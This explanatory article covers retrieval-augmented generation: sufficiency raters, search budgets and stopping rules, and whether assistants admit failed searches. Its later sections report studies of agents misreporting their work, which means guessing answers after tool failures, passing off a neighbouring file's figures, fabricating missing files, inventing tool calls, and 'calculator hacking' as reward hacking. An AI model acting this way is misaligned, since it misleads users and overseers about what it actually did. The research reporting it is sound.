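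When the evaluator rejected every document, Phi-3-mini answered from memory and did better than it did with doubtful documents. Doubtful documents may be worse than none, though the two cases also involved different kinds of questions. The system could not abstain in either case, because Corrective RAG always writes an answer, even if the web search finds nothing useful.

### Self-RAG

Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-RAG*, trained a model to do the checking as it writes. The model produces ordinary words and also special markers that record its judgments. There are four kinds:

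| Marker | What the model judges | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Whether to look something up | Yes, no, or continue |
| Relevance | Whether a passage helps with the question | Relevant or irrelevant |
| Support | Whether the passage backs up the sentence just written | Fully, partially or not at all |
| Usefulness | Whether the reply is useful | 1 to 5 |

To teach the model the markers, the researchers had GPT-4 label between 4,000 and 20,000 examples for each kind of marker. They trained a critic model on those labels, and its labels matched GPT-4's more than 90% of the time for most kinds. The critic then inserted markers into a large set of example answers. The final model learned from these to write both the text and the markers, so it doesn't need the critic when answering.

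Before each sentence, the model decides whether to search. If it does, it reads the retrieved passages separately and drafts one version of the sentence from each. It then scores every draft:

score = probability of the sentence + weighted sum of the relevance, support and usefulness scores

Each of those three scores is the probability that the model gives to the most favorable marker of that kind, such as "fully supported". The model keeps the highest-scoring drafts and continues from them. Without retraining the model, a developer can give the support score more weight to get better-founded answers, or have the model search less often when the task is creative writing.

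The support marker alone would not catch the near miss in the parental-leave example. The current leave page supports the sentence "The entitlement is 16 weeks", but the page covers only people who joined before 1 July 2026. The relevance marker would have to catch that mismatch. Because the procedure ranks drafts against one another, it can select a draft even when all of them are poor.

Self-RAG also depends on its training. When Yan and colleagues applied its procedure to ordinary Llama 2, which had never learned the markers, accuracy on PopQA was 29.0%, compared with 50.5% for plain retrieval. Corrective RAG can work with any model because its evaluator is separate.

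### Newer raters and harder tests

Chen and colleagues compared these methods in 2026 using pairs of texts, one sufficient and one insufficient, built from the same example. A method gets one point for giving the sufficient text the higher score and half a point for a tie, so guessing averages 0.5. They also built their own rater, RINSE, which combines three signals: whether the text covers every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model's internal state suggests that the passages are sufficient together.

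| Method | Average over six question sets | Lowest score on any set |
|---|---|---|
| RINSE | 0.837 | 0.684 |
| Joren and colleagues' prompt, with GPT-6 Luna | 0.784 | 0.676 |
| Self-RAG | 0.746 | 0.644 |
| Corrective RAG's evaluator | 0.632 | 0.549 |
| Joren and colleagues' prompt, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model | 0.540 | 0.514 |

These scores aren't comparable with the 93% accuracy on hand-labelled cases. GPT-6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, gave only yes-or-no labels, and its main weakness was failing to distinguish between the two texts in a pair. It gave both the same label in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the question set, while its average score implies that it put fewer than one pair in ten in the wrong order.

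Some of RINSE's lead also came from clues unrelated to sufficiency. On one question set, counting the passages scored 0.891, because sufficient texts tended to have a different number of passages from insufficient ones. When Chen and colleagues kept only pairs with equal numbers of passages, RINSE scored 0.773 there and GPT-6 Luna 0.774. On texts from real retrievers, RINSE averaged 0.813 and GPT-6 Luna 0.800. RINSE's clearer advantage is efficiency, since it runs on one graphics processor in about 37 milliseconds per question.

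Even a good rater made only a modest difference when used to decide which questions the 12 open models should answer. With the rater, the share of questions with insufficient text that the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share with sufficient text that they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%. At those rates, the rater blocks more well-supported answers than unsupported ones if fewer than about 38% of questions have insufficient text, so a company whose search usually works might be better off without it.

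A single label for the whole text also gives the user nothing to act on. *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) describes a system that instead breaks the question into the facts needed to answer it. To say which of two films came out first, the system needs both release dates. It searches for each one, checks that the passage is about the right film, and answers only if it has both. Otherwise it declines and names the missing fact. When Zhang and Sun deleted one fact from the collection, the system correctly named the missing fact in 87.6% of the cases where this could be checked. Answers written from only the passages it selected were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for answers written from everything retrieved.

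Google put a similar idea into a product in June 2026. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, give the example of a doctor who asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The search finds the first two, and a checking model detects that the allergic reactions are missing, which triggers another search. The full system answered 90.1% of questions correctly on a multi-step test, but that figure doesn't show how much the check contributed.

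### When sufficient text is wrong

None of this shows whether the text is true. Joren and colleagues deliberately count a text as sufficient even if its answer is wrong, because an assistant has no answer key when it replies. Answer keys can also be wrong. In Hu and colleagues' test, one key had an outdated tax figure, so four models lost the point for giving the current figure, which was in the retrieved statute. A rater that relied on the key would have rejected the correct statute.

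The price of that choice shows up when the definition meets the parental-leave question, to which the right answer is 20 weeks.

| Retrieved text | Sufficient? | Answer it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 policy, with 20 weeks | Yes | Right |
| Page for people who joined before 1 July 2026, with 16 weeks | No | None, if the system declines |
| 2024 handbook, with 12 weeks for everyone | Yes | Wrong |
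| An invented web page, with 30 weeks | Yes | Wrong |
| 2024 handbook and July 2026 policy, with nothing to show which applies | No | None, if the system declines |

The definition handles the near miss well. But it counts the old handbook as sufficient when that is the only text retrieved. If the correct policy is retrieved too, the two contradict each other and the text counts as insufficient. So the check is most likely to accept bad text when the search finds a single bad source, as in a data void.

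A rater could in principle notice that a document is old, since Joren and colleagues' prompt includes the date of the question. But the models that Ahmed and colleagues tested made little use of dates alone, and a rater built on such a model may well have the same weakness.

Comparing sources helps only if the search finds a good one. Qiu and colleagues' "refuted" label requires a passage that contradicts the drafted answer. Zhang and Sun's system chooses the value that the most passages support, so it would choose a value found in three copies of the 2024 handbook over one found in a single copy of the new policy.

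*TRIO* (2026) instead defines sufficiency by whether the model answers correctly. To create training labels for its judge, it has the answering model write 16 answers from the same text, which is labeled sufficient if all 16 are correct and insufficient if all 16 are wrong. A stale document that misleads the model every time would therefore be correctly labeled insufficient. But a useless document would be labeled sufficient whenever the model already knows the answer. Chen and colleagues object to this kind of training because it teaches a system what the model remembers rather than what the text contains. The judge also has no correct answers to check against once it is in use, so to reject the 2024 handbook, it would still need some sign in the text or the company's records that the rules had changed.

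## Searching again and knowing when to stop

A system that rates its retrieved text as insufficient can search again with different words instead of declining immediately, but it needs a way to determine when to stop.

### The search loop

For the parental-leave question, the loop might go like this:

1. The model searches for "parental leave joined after 1 July 2026" and gets the page for people who joined earlier.
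2. It reads the page and notes what is missing, which is the entitlement for later joiners.
3. It rewrites the query, perhaps as "new starter family leave policy", and searches again.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it answers, declines or uses up its search budget, the number of searches the developer allows.

Deep research agents, which are built for long investigations, can repeat this loop dozens of times. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepSearchQA* that such an agent has to tell "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist". As with a single search, the retrieved pages alone don't show which is true.

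How much a failed search reveals depends on how good the search is. Let p be the probability that the collection holds the answer, and r the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After n failed searches, the probability that the answer is there is:

P(there | n failures) = p(1 − r)^n / (p(1 − r)^n + 1 − p)

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the probability p that the answer is in the collection is 0.8. If the probability r that a search finds an answer that is there is 0.9, one failed search lowers p to 29%, and three lower it to less than 1%. If r is only 0.3, p is still 58% after three failed searches. An assistant searching a small, tidy handbook can therefore give up much sooner than one looking for an obscure fact on the web.

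The formula also assumes that each search is independent of the earlier ones. In *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate*, Soudani, Lingg and colleagues (2026) followed seven agents and found that later searches increasingly returned documents the agent had already seen. A tenth failed search adds very little evidence if it returns the same documents as the earlier ones.

### Over-searching

Searching can also make a model less likely to decline to answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. Each unanswerable question had an answerable counterpart of similar wording and length. The models answered each question once without search and once with up to ten Wikipedia searches, each returning three passages.

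On average, search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered correct abstention on the unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. These are changes of 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points. The paper reports them as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes.

Much of the fall comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose correct abstention dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight models fell by only about 2.5 points, from 52.7% to 50.2%, while their accuracy on answerable questions rose by more than 12 points. The table gives correct abstention before and after adding search.

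| Kind of question | Example | All nine models | Without Hermes3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | 65.0% → 60.4% | 63.1% → 63.5% |
| False premise | How many eggs do tigers lay? | 69.6% → 60.7% | 67.8% → 64.1% |
| Missing detail | What is the capital of Georgia? | 27.7% → 22.0% | 27.1% → 23.2% |

For most of these models, search did no harm on unknowable facts and modest harm on the other two kinds. The models were already bad at noticing a missing detail, such as whether "Georgia" means the country or the US state, and search made that worse by supplying one interpretation. When asked "Who was playing when the shooting started?", Llama-3.2-3B asked which shooting the user meant if it had no search, but with search it named Damageplan, the band on stage during a 2004 nightclub shooting.

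Despite the paper's title, the models seldom searched many times. On the questions that six of them handled correctly, they averaged 0.62 searches per question, when 0.36 would have been enough. So the main results are mostly about the effect of a single search.

In a separate test of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3% as the search limit rose from zero to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions jumped with the first search and peaked at around seven searches.

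Xie and colleagues wanted to keep retrieval failures out of their results, so they took their unanswerable questions from existing tests rather than real search logs. They acknowledge that real users may ask different things. The questions are unanswerable in principle, so the study doesn't show what a model does when an answer exists but the search misses it, as in the parental-leave case.

### What a correct reply costs

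Xie and colleagues compare the benefit of searching with its cost by dividing the total cost of a set of questions by the number of correct replies. A correct reply is a right answer to an answerable question or an abstention on an unanswerable one.

Tokens per correctness = total cost ÷ number of correct replies

Cost of one question = tokens written + 0.25 × tokens read + 500 × searches

In an invented example, a model answers ten questions without searching, reading 80 tokens and writing 200 for each. The metric counts this as 220 per question, or 2,200 in all. If five replies are correct, dividing the total by five gives a score of 440. If the model instead searches once per question and reads 600 tokens, the count rises to 850 per question, or 8,500 in all. With six correct replies, the score is 1,417. Searching added 6,300 tokens to the total and produced one more correct reply. Whether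 that is wasteful depends on the value of the sixth reply, which the metric doesn't measure.

The figure of 500 tokens per search is also doubtful. Xie and colleagues base it on prices of $5 per 1,000 searches and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens, so their scores understate the cost of searching.

In the main test, search doubled the average score from 382 to 765. For o4-mini, raising the limit to 19 searches increased the average score from 722 to 9,120. Most of that increase did not make replies more accurate, since 60.9% were correct with up to three searches and 60.1% with up to 19.

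### Why evidence of absence is rare

Models decline far more reliably when a document indicates that no answer exists. Xie and colleagues sorted the unanswerable questions by the documents each search had found. GPT-4o-mini abstained correctly 18.0% of the time when the documents only seemed to support an answer, and 91.1% of the time when they only signalled that there was none. The other five models showed the same pattern.

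This evidence is observational, and questions that bring up such signals may simply be easier to recognise as flawed. The sorting was also rough, because the model that did it was told only to check whether a document contained a reason to abstain. Some documents in the "supporting" group may therefore have been irrelevant rather than supportive.

Such signals appeared in only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions. People seldom write down what they don't know or don't have. Few companies, for example, publish a list of the policies they lack. A model that finds no such signal may treat its absence as a sign that it hasn't searched hard enough.

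The quality of the collection had a large effect on cost and a small one on accuracy. These are averages for six models:

| Collection | Answerable questions right | Correct abstention | Tokens per correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 2025 | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 71.1% | 47.9% | 900 |
| Noisy web text without Wikipedia | 70.1% | 50.1% | 2,607 |
| Live web search | 72.3% | 46.5% | 902 |

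With the noisy text, models spent over three times as much per correct reply as with current Wikipedia, but they declined to answer about as well. Consistently poor results may make it easier to see that there is nothing to find. Models were worst at abstaining with live search, perhaps because the web offers some sort of answer to almost any question.

Earlier questions in a conversation also affected whether the model abstained. Xie and colleagues put up to eight questions before the one they scored. GPT-4o-mini became less likely to abstain on the last question when the earlier ones were answerable, but its abstention held steady or improved slightly when they were unanswerable. An employee who has had several good answers from an HR assistant may therefore be more likely to get a bad one when the documents don't cover the next question.

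Xie and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt and one to the collection:

| Change | Answerable questions right | Correct abstention | Tokens per correct reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Telling the model that a question may be unanswerable | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| The same, with five worked examples | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Having the model first judge whether the question is answerable | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
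| Adding ten documents per question on why the information is unavailable | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

The added documents helped little, probably because they ranked too low or because ordinary documents outnumbered them. The prompts helped more and made replies cheaper. But their worked examples include a question about the US president in 2050, which closely resembles the test questions, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of questions.

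Half the questions in the test have no answer, which also makes these fixes look more effective. The plain instruction lowers the score on answerable questions by 1.5 points and raises it on unanswerable ones by 10. If both kinds of error do equal harm, the instruction helps overall only when more than about 13% of users' questions are unanswerable.

### When the answer is missing from the collection

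Other researchers have removed the answer from a collection and let an agent search for it, which is closer to the parental-leave case. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) did this with hard research questions. Six models answered an average of 26.1% of them from memory, counting a question as answered if any of four attempts was right. When the same models could search a collection with the supporting documents removed, the average fell to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

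The agents apparently abandoned correct answers because they couldn't confirm them. More than half of their queries started from their own guesses rather than from anything they had found. After a failed search, they often just rephrased the query. But the scoring gives no credit for declining to answer, so agents may have lost some points by reasonably withholding answers they couldn't confirm.

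A search tool could help by reporting when it finds nothing useful. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) deleted the relevant articles from a copy of Wikipedia and varied what the tool returned. The table shows how often two models then abstained on 257 questions from Natural Questions.

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The five nearest passages, as usual | 15.2% | 15.6% |
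| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 20.6% | 17.5% |
| An empty list | 85.6% | 25.3% |
| A message that it found no reliable results and the collection may lack the answer | 90.7% | 34.2% |
| The same message, suggesting another query or the answer "unknown" | 94.9% | 69.6% |

The warning barely helped while the passages were still available. The message also had little effect on stronger models. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained only 2.7% of the time after the plain message. It answered 46.3% of the questions correctly from memory and gave a wrong or hedged answer to another 46.3%. An instruction in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) raised abstention to 21.4% with the ordinary tool.

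In this experiment, the tool was always right about when the answer was missing because the researchers had deleted it. A real tool has to estimate whether the answer is missing. With false alarms limited to 5%, a detector that used only the search scores caught 16% of the missing answers on these questions. A language model judge caught 61%, but it also reported a failed search on 28% of the questions that the collection could answer. Sufficiency raters have the same weakness.

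*MuninAI* (2026), a paper on an assistant for small research groups, reports better results. For each of about 50 scientific questions, its developers removed the one paper needed to answer it. Depending on the model, the assistant then declined 80% to 89% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Its software has the model read the source in full before answering and includes an explicit way to handle questions whose source isn't in the collection. The sample is small, and models are less likely to remember the details of a single scientific paper than facts from Wikipedia.

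### Searching for too long

*Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* examined six agents on 830 hard questions and found that they usually found useful evidence early or not at all. Agents that failed searched for longer than those that succeeded. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while the least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33.

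The researchers estimate that a limit of 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's accuracy. They assume an agent cut off after finding the key document would still have given the same answer.

Extra searches are usually just wasteful, but occasionally they do harm. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) examined Search-R1, a small model trained to search, on 200 questions. Of its 523 searches, 27.3% came when it could already have answered correctly. The extra searching was merely wasteful on 60 questions, but on 10 it turned a right answer into a wrong one.

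Training is part of the cause. *SAAS* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded only for its final answer, with no penalty for unnecessary searches. By the end of training, nearly half of its search steps were redundant.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) placed an unanswerable step inside longer questions and gave ten recent models up to eight searches. It counted a refusal as correct only if the model gave the right reason. With search, models lost 20% to 67% of the correct refusals they had made without it, and only 4% to 17% of their other replies became correct refusals.

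The models failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of the questions as if nothing were wrong with them and almost never ran out of searches. Qwen3.6-27B did that on only 26.1% of the questions, but on 54.8% it used up its searches without replying. A commercial product would probably have prompted it for a final reply, but the researchers didn't, so some of those failures come from the test's rules.

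### Stopping too soon

An agent that has to compile a complete list can stop searching too soon. Gupta and colleagues wrote 900 research tasks, many of which ask for every item that meets some conditions, such as all countries with one to two million people and a high measles vaccination rate. The best system, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent, gave exactly the right set 66.1% of the time. Some agents stopped before finding the obscure items. Others found every correct item but also included wrong ones, as the Google agent did in 10.3% of its replies.

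One task required airport rankings from an Excel file. GPT-5 Pro found the file, said it couldn't open it, and stopped. The Google agent had the same problem but looked elsewhere and got part of the answer. GPT-5 Pro was honest about the failure, but the scoring treats any reply with no correct items as completely wrong.

Agents also stop early when the first results look good enough. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents on sites that steer buyers toward certain products. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought an acceptable product when there was a better one further down. An assistant searching for facts could stop early in the same way if a passage at the top of the results comes close to answering the question but doesn't.

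*HALT* (2026) checks whether the evidence found so far covers the whole question. By that measure, a 7-billion-parameter agent stopped too soon on 51% to 79% of questions, depending on the question set. The check can therefore prolong a search as well as end one.

### Budgets and stopping rules

The simplest control is a fixed limit on searches or other tool calls. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reports that with a limit of 10 calls, an agent ran out on 118 of 258 questions. With a limit of 30, it ran out on 11, and a higher limit brought no measurable gain. The right limit will differ for other collections.

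Allowing an agent more tool calls doesn't help if it doesn't use them. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question whether its budget was 30 calls or 100. Agents got better results when they were told how much of their budget remained.

But a model that knows its budget may search until the budget is nearly gone. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, replaced search results with unrelated paragraphs and asked each model whether the latest result was useful. Models recognised the useless results 97% to 100% of the time but mostly kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven models stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only one of 284 questions at that point, although it got 114 right when forced to answer.

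To find out what makes an agent stop, Zhang and colleagues compared two situations at the same step of the search:

Δ = P(answers | every result so far was useless) − P(answers | latest result was useless, an earlier one was useful)

Δ is positive if an agent becomes more likely to stop after a run of failures, and zero if it stops only because time is running out. The four ordinary open models scored between −0.11 and −0.02, so a long run of failures did not make them more likely to stop.

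Prompting affected when the models stopped searching, but it didn't make them respond consistently to the evidence. When the three smallest models were told they had eight actions, they tended to answer on the eighth. With 16 actions, they waited until the sixteenth, ran about twice as many searches on a broken source, and did no better. Adding the rule "answer after five useless results" to the prompt only partly worked, and only for some models.

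Enforcing the rule in software worked better. After the model had judged five results useless, the software removed every option except answering. Haiku's success rate across working and broken sources rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. The limit of five suited this test, where a source that recovered did so after at most three failures. A developer would have to tune the limit for a real source.

However, those extra right answers came from memory, and the model got credit for them whether or not it said so. It would be safer for the software to let the model decline to answer, or to make it disclose that its searches had failed.

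Counting failures is crude, because a search can return relevant text and still make no progress. Soudani and colleagues' controller tracks several signals, including how many of the question's requirements the agent has covered and how much of each result is new:

Novelty = documents not seen before ÷ documents returned

If a search returns five documents and the agent has already seen four, novelty is 0.2. The controller can then let the agent continue, steer it toward a requirement it has neglected, or make it stop and answer. On a set of hard research questions, this saved 14 searches and raised accuracy by 3% on average.

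*Don't Stop Early* (2026) has its agents write down what would count as enough evidence before each step, so that a plausible first result doesn't lower the standard. *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (2026) applies a stricter test, allowing the model to search again only if it can name a specific missing fact or document, or write a query aimed at the gap. A general call for "more detail" or "better evidence" is not a sufficient reason to continue.

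In the parental-leave case, "the entitlement for people who joined after 1 July 2026" would pass that test, so the search would continue. It would pass again after every later failure, because failed searches don't make the missing fact any less specific. A developer would still need a budget or a limit on repeated failures to end the loop.

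## Whether assistants admit that a search failed

After searching, an assistant gives an answer or says it has none, and often adds an account of what it did, such as "I checked the HR documents." Most tests score only the answer. The account can be false even when the answer is right, and users often can't check it because they don't see the full record of searches.

### A wrong answer and a false account

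Suppose the parental-leave search times out. The right answer is 20 weeks, but nothing in the assistant's context shows that. It could still reply in any of four ways:

| | True account | False account |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "I couldn't open the policy. Going by similar companies, I'd guess 20 weeks." | "I checked the policy, and it gives 20 weeks." |
| Wrong answer | "I couldn't open the policy. Going by similar companies, I'd guess 16 weeks." | "I checked the policy, and it gives 16 weeks." |

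Both replies in the top row get full marks on a test that scores only the answers. Over many questions, though, an employee is better off with an assistant that truthfully reports how its searches went, because the employee can tell from its replies when to check with HR.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report that came out with the model, calls a reply deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, give a more formal definition. They let Φ be 1 if a task appears to have succeeded and 0 if it appears to have failed, and work it out twice, from the model's final report and from the record of what it did. Deception occurs when:

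Φ(final report) > Φ(record of actions)

This is true only when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. Both replies in the right-hand column qualify, including the lucky guess. The formula misses some false accounts. If the search timed out and the assistant replies "I searched all the HR documents and found nothing," both sides are 0, although the assistant never searched anything. Neither definition requires an intention to mislead, so "deception" here describes the reply, not a motive.

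How easily a model can give a true account depends on what it receives when a tool fails. The tool's output enters the model's context as text, in the same way as a web page would. These examples are invented:

| What happened | What the model receives | True account | False account |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search timed out | A short error message | "I couldn't reach the HR documents." | "The HR documents have no such rule." |
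| The search found nothing | An empty list | "My search of the 2026 folder found nothing." | "According to the policy, you get 16 weeks." |
| The software cut the page short | The first part of the policy, perhaps ending in mid-sentence | "I could read only the first part." | "I read the whole policy, and it doesn't mention pay." |

An error message is the clearest sign that retrieval failed. A page may be cut short without any notice, so a model that wrongly reports reading the whole page may have had no sign that text was missing.

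### Broken browsers and missing images

OpenAI had found that its reasoning model o3 sometimes made false claims about what it had done. When a browsing tool was unreliable, for example, earlier models would invent the information they were supposed to look up. For the next model, gpt-5-thinking, the company added training on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, and rewarded the model for honestly admitting that it couldn't complete them. There were three kinds:

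- coding tasks with an obstacle that the model could not remove, such as missing network access;
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or set to return error codes;
- requests with something important removed, such as a question about an image that wasn't there.

OpenAI then measured how often each model's replies were deceptive in similar situations. The missing-image test used questions about scientific charts from the CharXiv dataset, with the charts removed.

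| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Coding tasks | 47% | 17% |

These are large improvements, but the tests closely resemble the training, so they don't show how well the honesty carries over to other kinds of failure. The two models also differ in many other ways, and OpenAI did not report results for a version of gpt-5-thinking without the special training. On AbstentionBench, the share of vague, flawed or unanswerable questions on which the model correctly held back rose only from 44% to 53%. Learning to report a broken tool may therefore do little to help a model notice a bad question.

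A model could also learn to report failure too readily, when it should have tried another route, as GPT-5 Pro did when it couldn't open the Excel file in *DeepSearchQA*. A test in which every tool is broken can't detect this problem, since giving up is always the right response.

### Failures that agents leave out of their reports

Guo and colleagues tested 11 models, including GPT-5, on 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, economics and law. Most of the tasks involve files rather than web searches, but in both cases, when a tool fails, the user sees only the final report. The researchers never encouraged the models to lie in their instructions. In the single-file tasks, they told the model that everything it needed was in the attached file.

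The researchers set up five kinds of failure, with about 40 tasks for each. A reply counted as honest if it mentioned the failure or said where the answer really came from. The table shows how often models did neither.

| What went wrong | Lowest of 11 models | Highest | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file was broken | 27.5% | 97.5% | 62.5% |
| The file opened but lacked the information | 55.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% |
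| The file wouldn't open, and the model used a similar file next to it | 2.5% | 90.0% | 42.5% |
| The model had no tool for downloading a file | 30.0% | 97.5% | 72.5% |
| The file to download did not exist | 0% | 82.5% | 0% |

Models concealed failed searches in several ways, including by guessing. One couldn't find the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, but chose a number and gave a plausible explanation for it. The logs of such cases contain lines such as "Dose found: None", followed by a definite answer.

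When the requested file would not open, other models took figures from a file with a similar name and presented them as coming from the original. In the parental-leave case, an assistant doing this would fail to open the July 2026 policy, read the 2024 handbook in the same folder, and tell the employee "The new policy gives 12 weeks." This is worse than citing an outdated document openly, because the employee would not know that the answer came from the 2024 handbook.

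The most elaborate way to hide a failed download was to fabricate the missing file. Some models wrote a medical record or policy report, saved it under the requested name, and analysed it as if they had downloaded it. When the file did not exist, this happened in about 45% of tasks on average, and in 70% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. GPT-5 often wrote such files too, but labelled them as synthetic, so Guo and colleagues counted it as honest.

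The paper suggests that OpenAI's training explains why GPT-5 did better on the two kinds of download task. That fits GPT-5's results on the labelled files and its perfect score when the file did not exist. It fits less well with the results when the download tool was missing. GPT-5 failed to report that problem 72.5% of the time, about the same as the average model.

GPT-5 also did much worse with a broken file reader, at 62.5%, than gpt-5-thinking did with broken browsing tools in OpenAI's own test, at 11%. The two tests use different tasks and judges, so the gap has several possible causes. One is that many of the file tasks demanded a fixed format, such as picking one of several options, which left little room to report a problem. The researchers removed that demand for three other models:

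| Model | Failure undisclosed, fixed format | Failure undisclosed, free format |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 87.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.0% | 72.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5% | 52.5% |

Developers often require a fixed format so that other software can read the reply. If the format has no place for "the file would not open", an honest reply is harder to give. By contrast, Walters and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna was less likely to agree with false claims when the format included a final answer line that offered "cannot verify".

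A few sentences telling the models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped. Undisclosed failures fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50.0% for Kimi and from 77.5% to 30.0% for GLM.

These rates have some weaknesses. GPT-5 judged all the replies, including its own. The agents also had a working web search, so some of the undisclosed answers may have come from real pages rather than guesses, though the user would still have believed they came from the file.

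### Tools and attachments that aren't there

In OpenAI's tests and most of the file tasks, the model has a tool that doesn't work. Anthropic has also tested prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have, and prompts that refer to missing material, such as a file the user didn't attach. It calls the resulting errors input hallucinations.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results for Anthropic's April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models replied without hallucinating. When a tool was absent, Mythos Preview did so 84.8% of the time, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. When material was missing, Mythos Preview did so 93.8% of the time.

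The earlier models often made up a tool call and its result, as if they had really queried a database or run a command. This is worse than an unsupported answer, because a user who checks the record will find invented evidence there. Mythos Preview instead stated that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, measures input hallucination. This means inventing or seriously misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or the user's earlier messages. In the test, one model probes the behavior of Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 sessions, and another scores each session on several dozen traits. A separate score covers false claims that a task is complete. Mythos 5.1 scored better than earlier Claude models on both measures.

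Lower scores are better on this scale, unlike the Mythos Preview percentages, where higher is better. The scores also don't show what share of replies were false. The judge scores each session for nearly every trait, even those barely relevant to the session, and Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

Anthropic also used a classifier during training to flag episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On a set of training tasks shared by several models, the classifier flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic built it to flag only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher.

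A model can also mislead by leaving something out, which a check for false statements would miss. In another test, Anthropic gave Claude coding tasks whose solution was already somewhere in the files, for instance in a change that someone had later reversed. Mythos 5.1 used such an answer without telling the user where it came from 70.1% of the time. The sample was small and the setting is very different from a web search, but presenting a found solution as new work resembles an undisclosed fallback.

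### The browser used as a calculator

Models may not behave as well in ordinary use as they do in tests, because they often recognise tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own behavior as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from several ordinary test suites as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

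A model's awareness of being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. According to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic read its models' internal states and linked this awareness to an actual choice in 35% of audit sessions for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for its successor, Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this makes the models look better or worse. Honesty scores could therefore be too high, by an unknown amount.

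Evidence from real conversations is valuable, even though it comes from the companies that make the assistants. OpenAI used a second model to read the reasoning behind a large, representative set of ChatGPT replies. This monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal set of examples, 81% of the replies it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. Deception may be rarer in ordinary conversations than in those examples, so a larger share of the flags there could be false alarms.

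The percentages cover many kinds of deception, some of them minor. One kind, deciding not to cite sources despite an instruction to do so, became more common in gpt-5-thinking. In many of those cases, the model had no relevant source to cite.

A stranger behavior appeared in November 2025 with GPT-5.1, which used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. For example, a user might ask what 16 weeks of leave would cost an employer. The model would do the multiplication in the browser tool and present the result as if it had looked something up, which would be misleading even if the number were correct.

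OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this "calculator hacking" as a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. If training rewards a model for using the browser but doesn't check what the browser was used for, a pointless call gets the same reward as a useful one. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misaligned behavior OpenAI found in the traffic it studied, from August 2025 to March 2026. It peaked in GPT-5.1, where it was more common than any other kind of misaligned behavior in any of the models.

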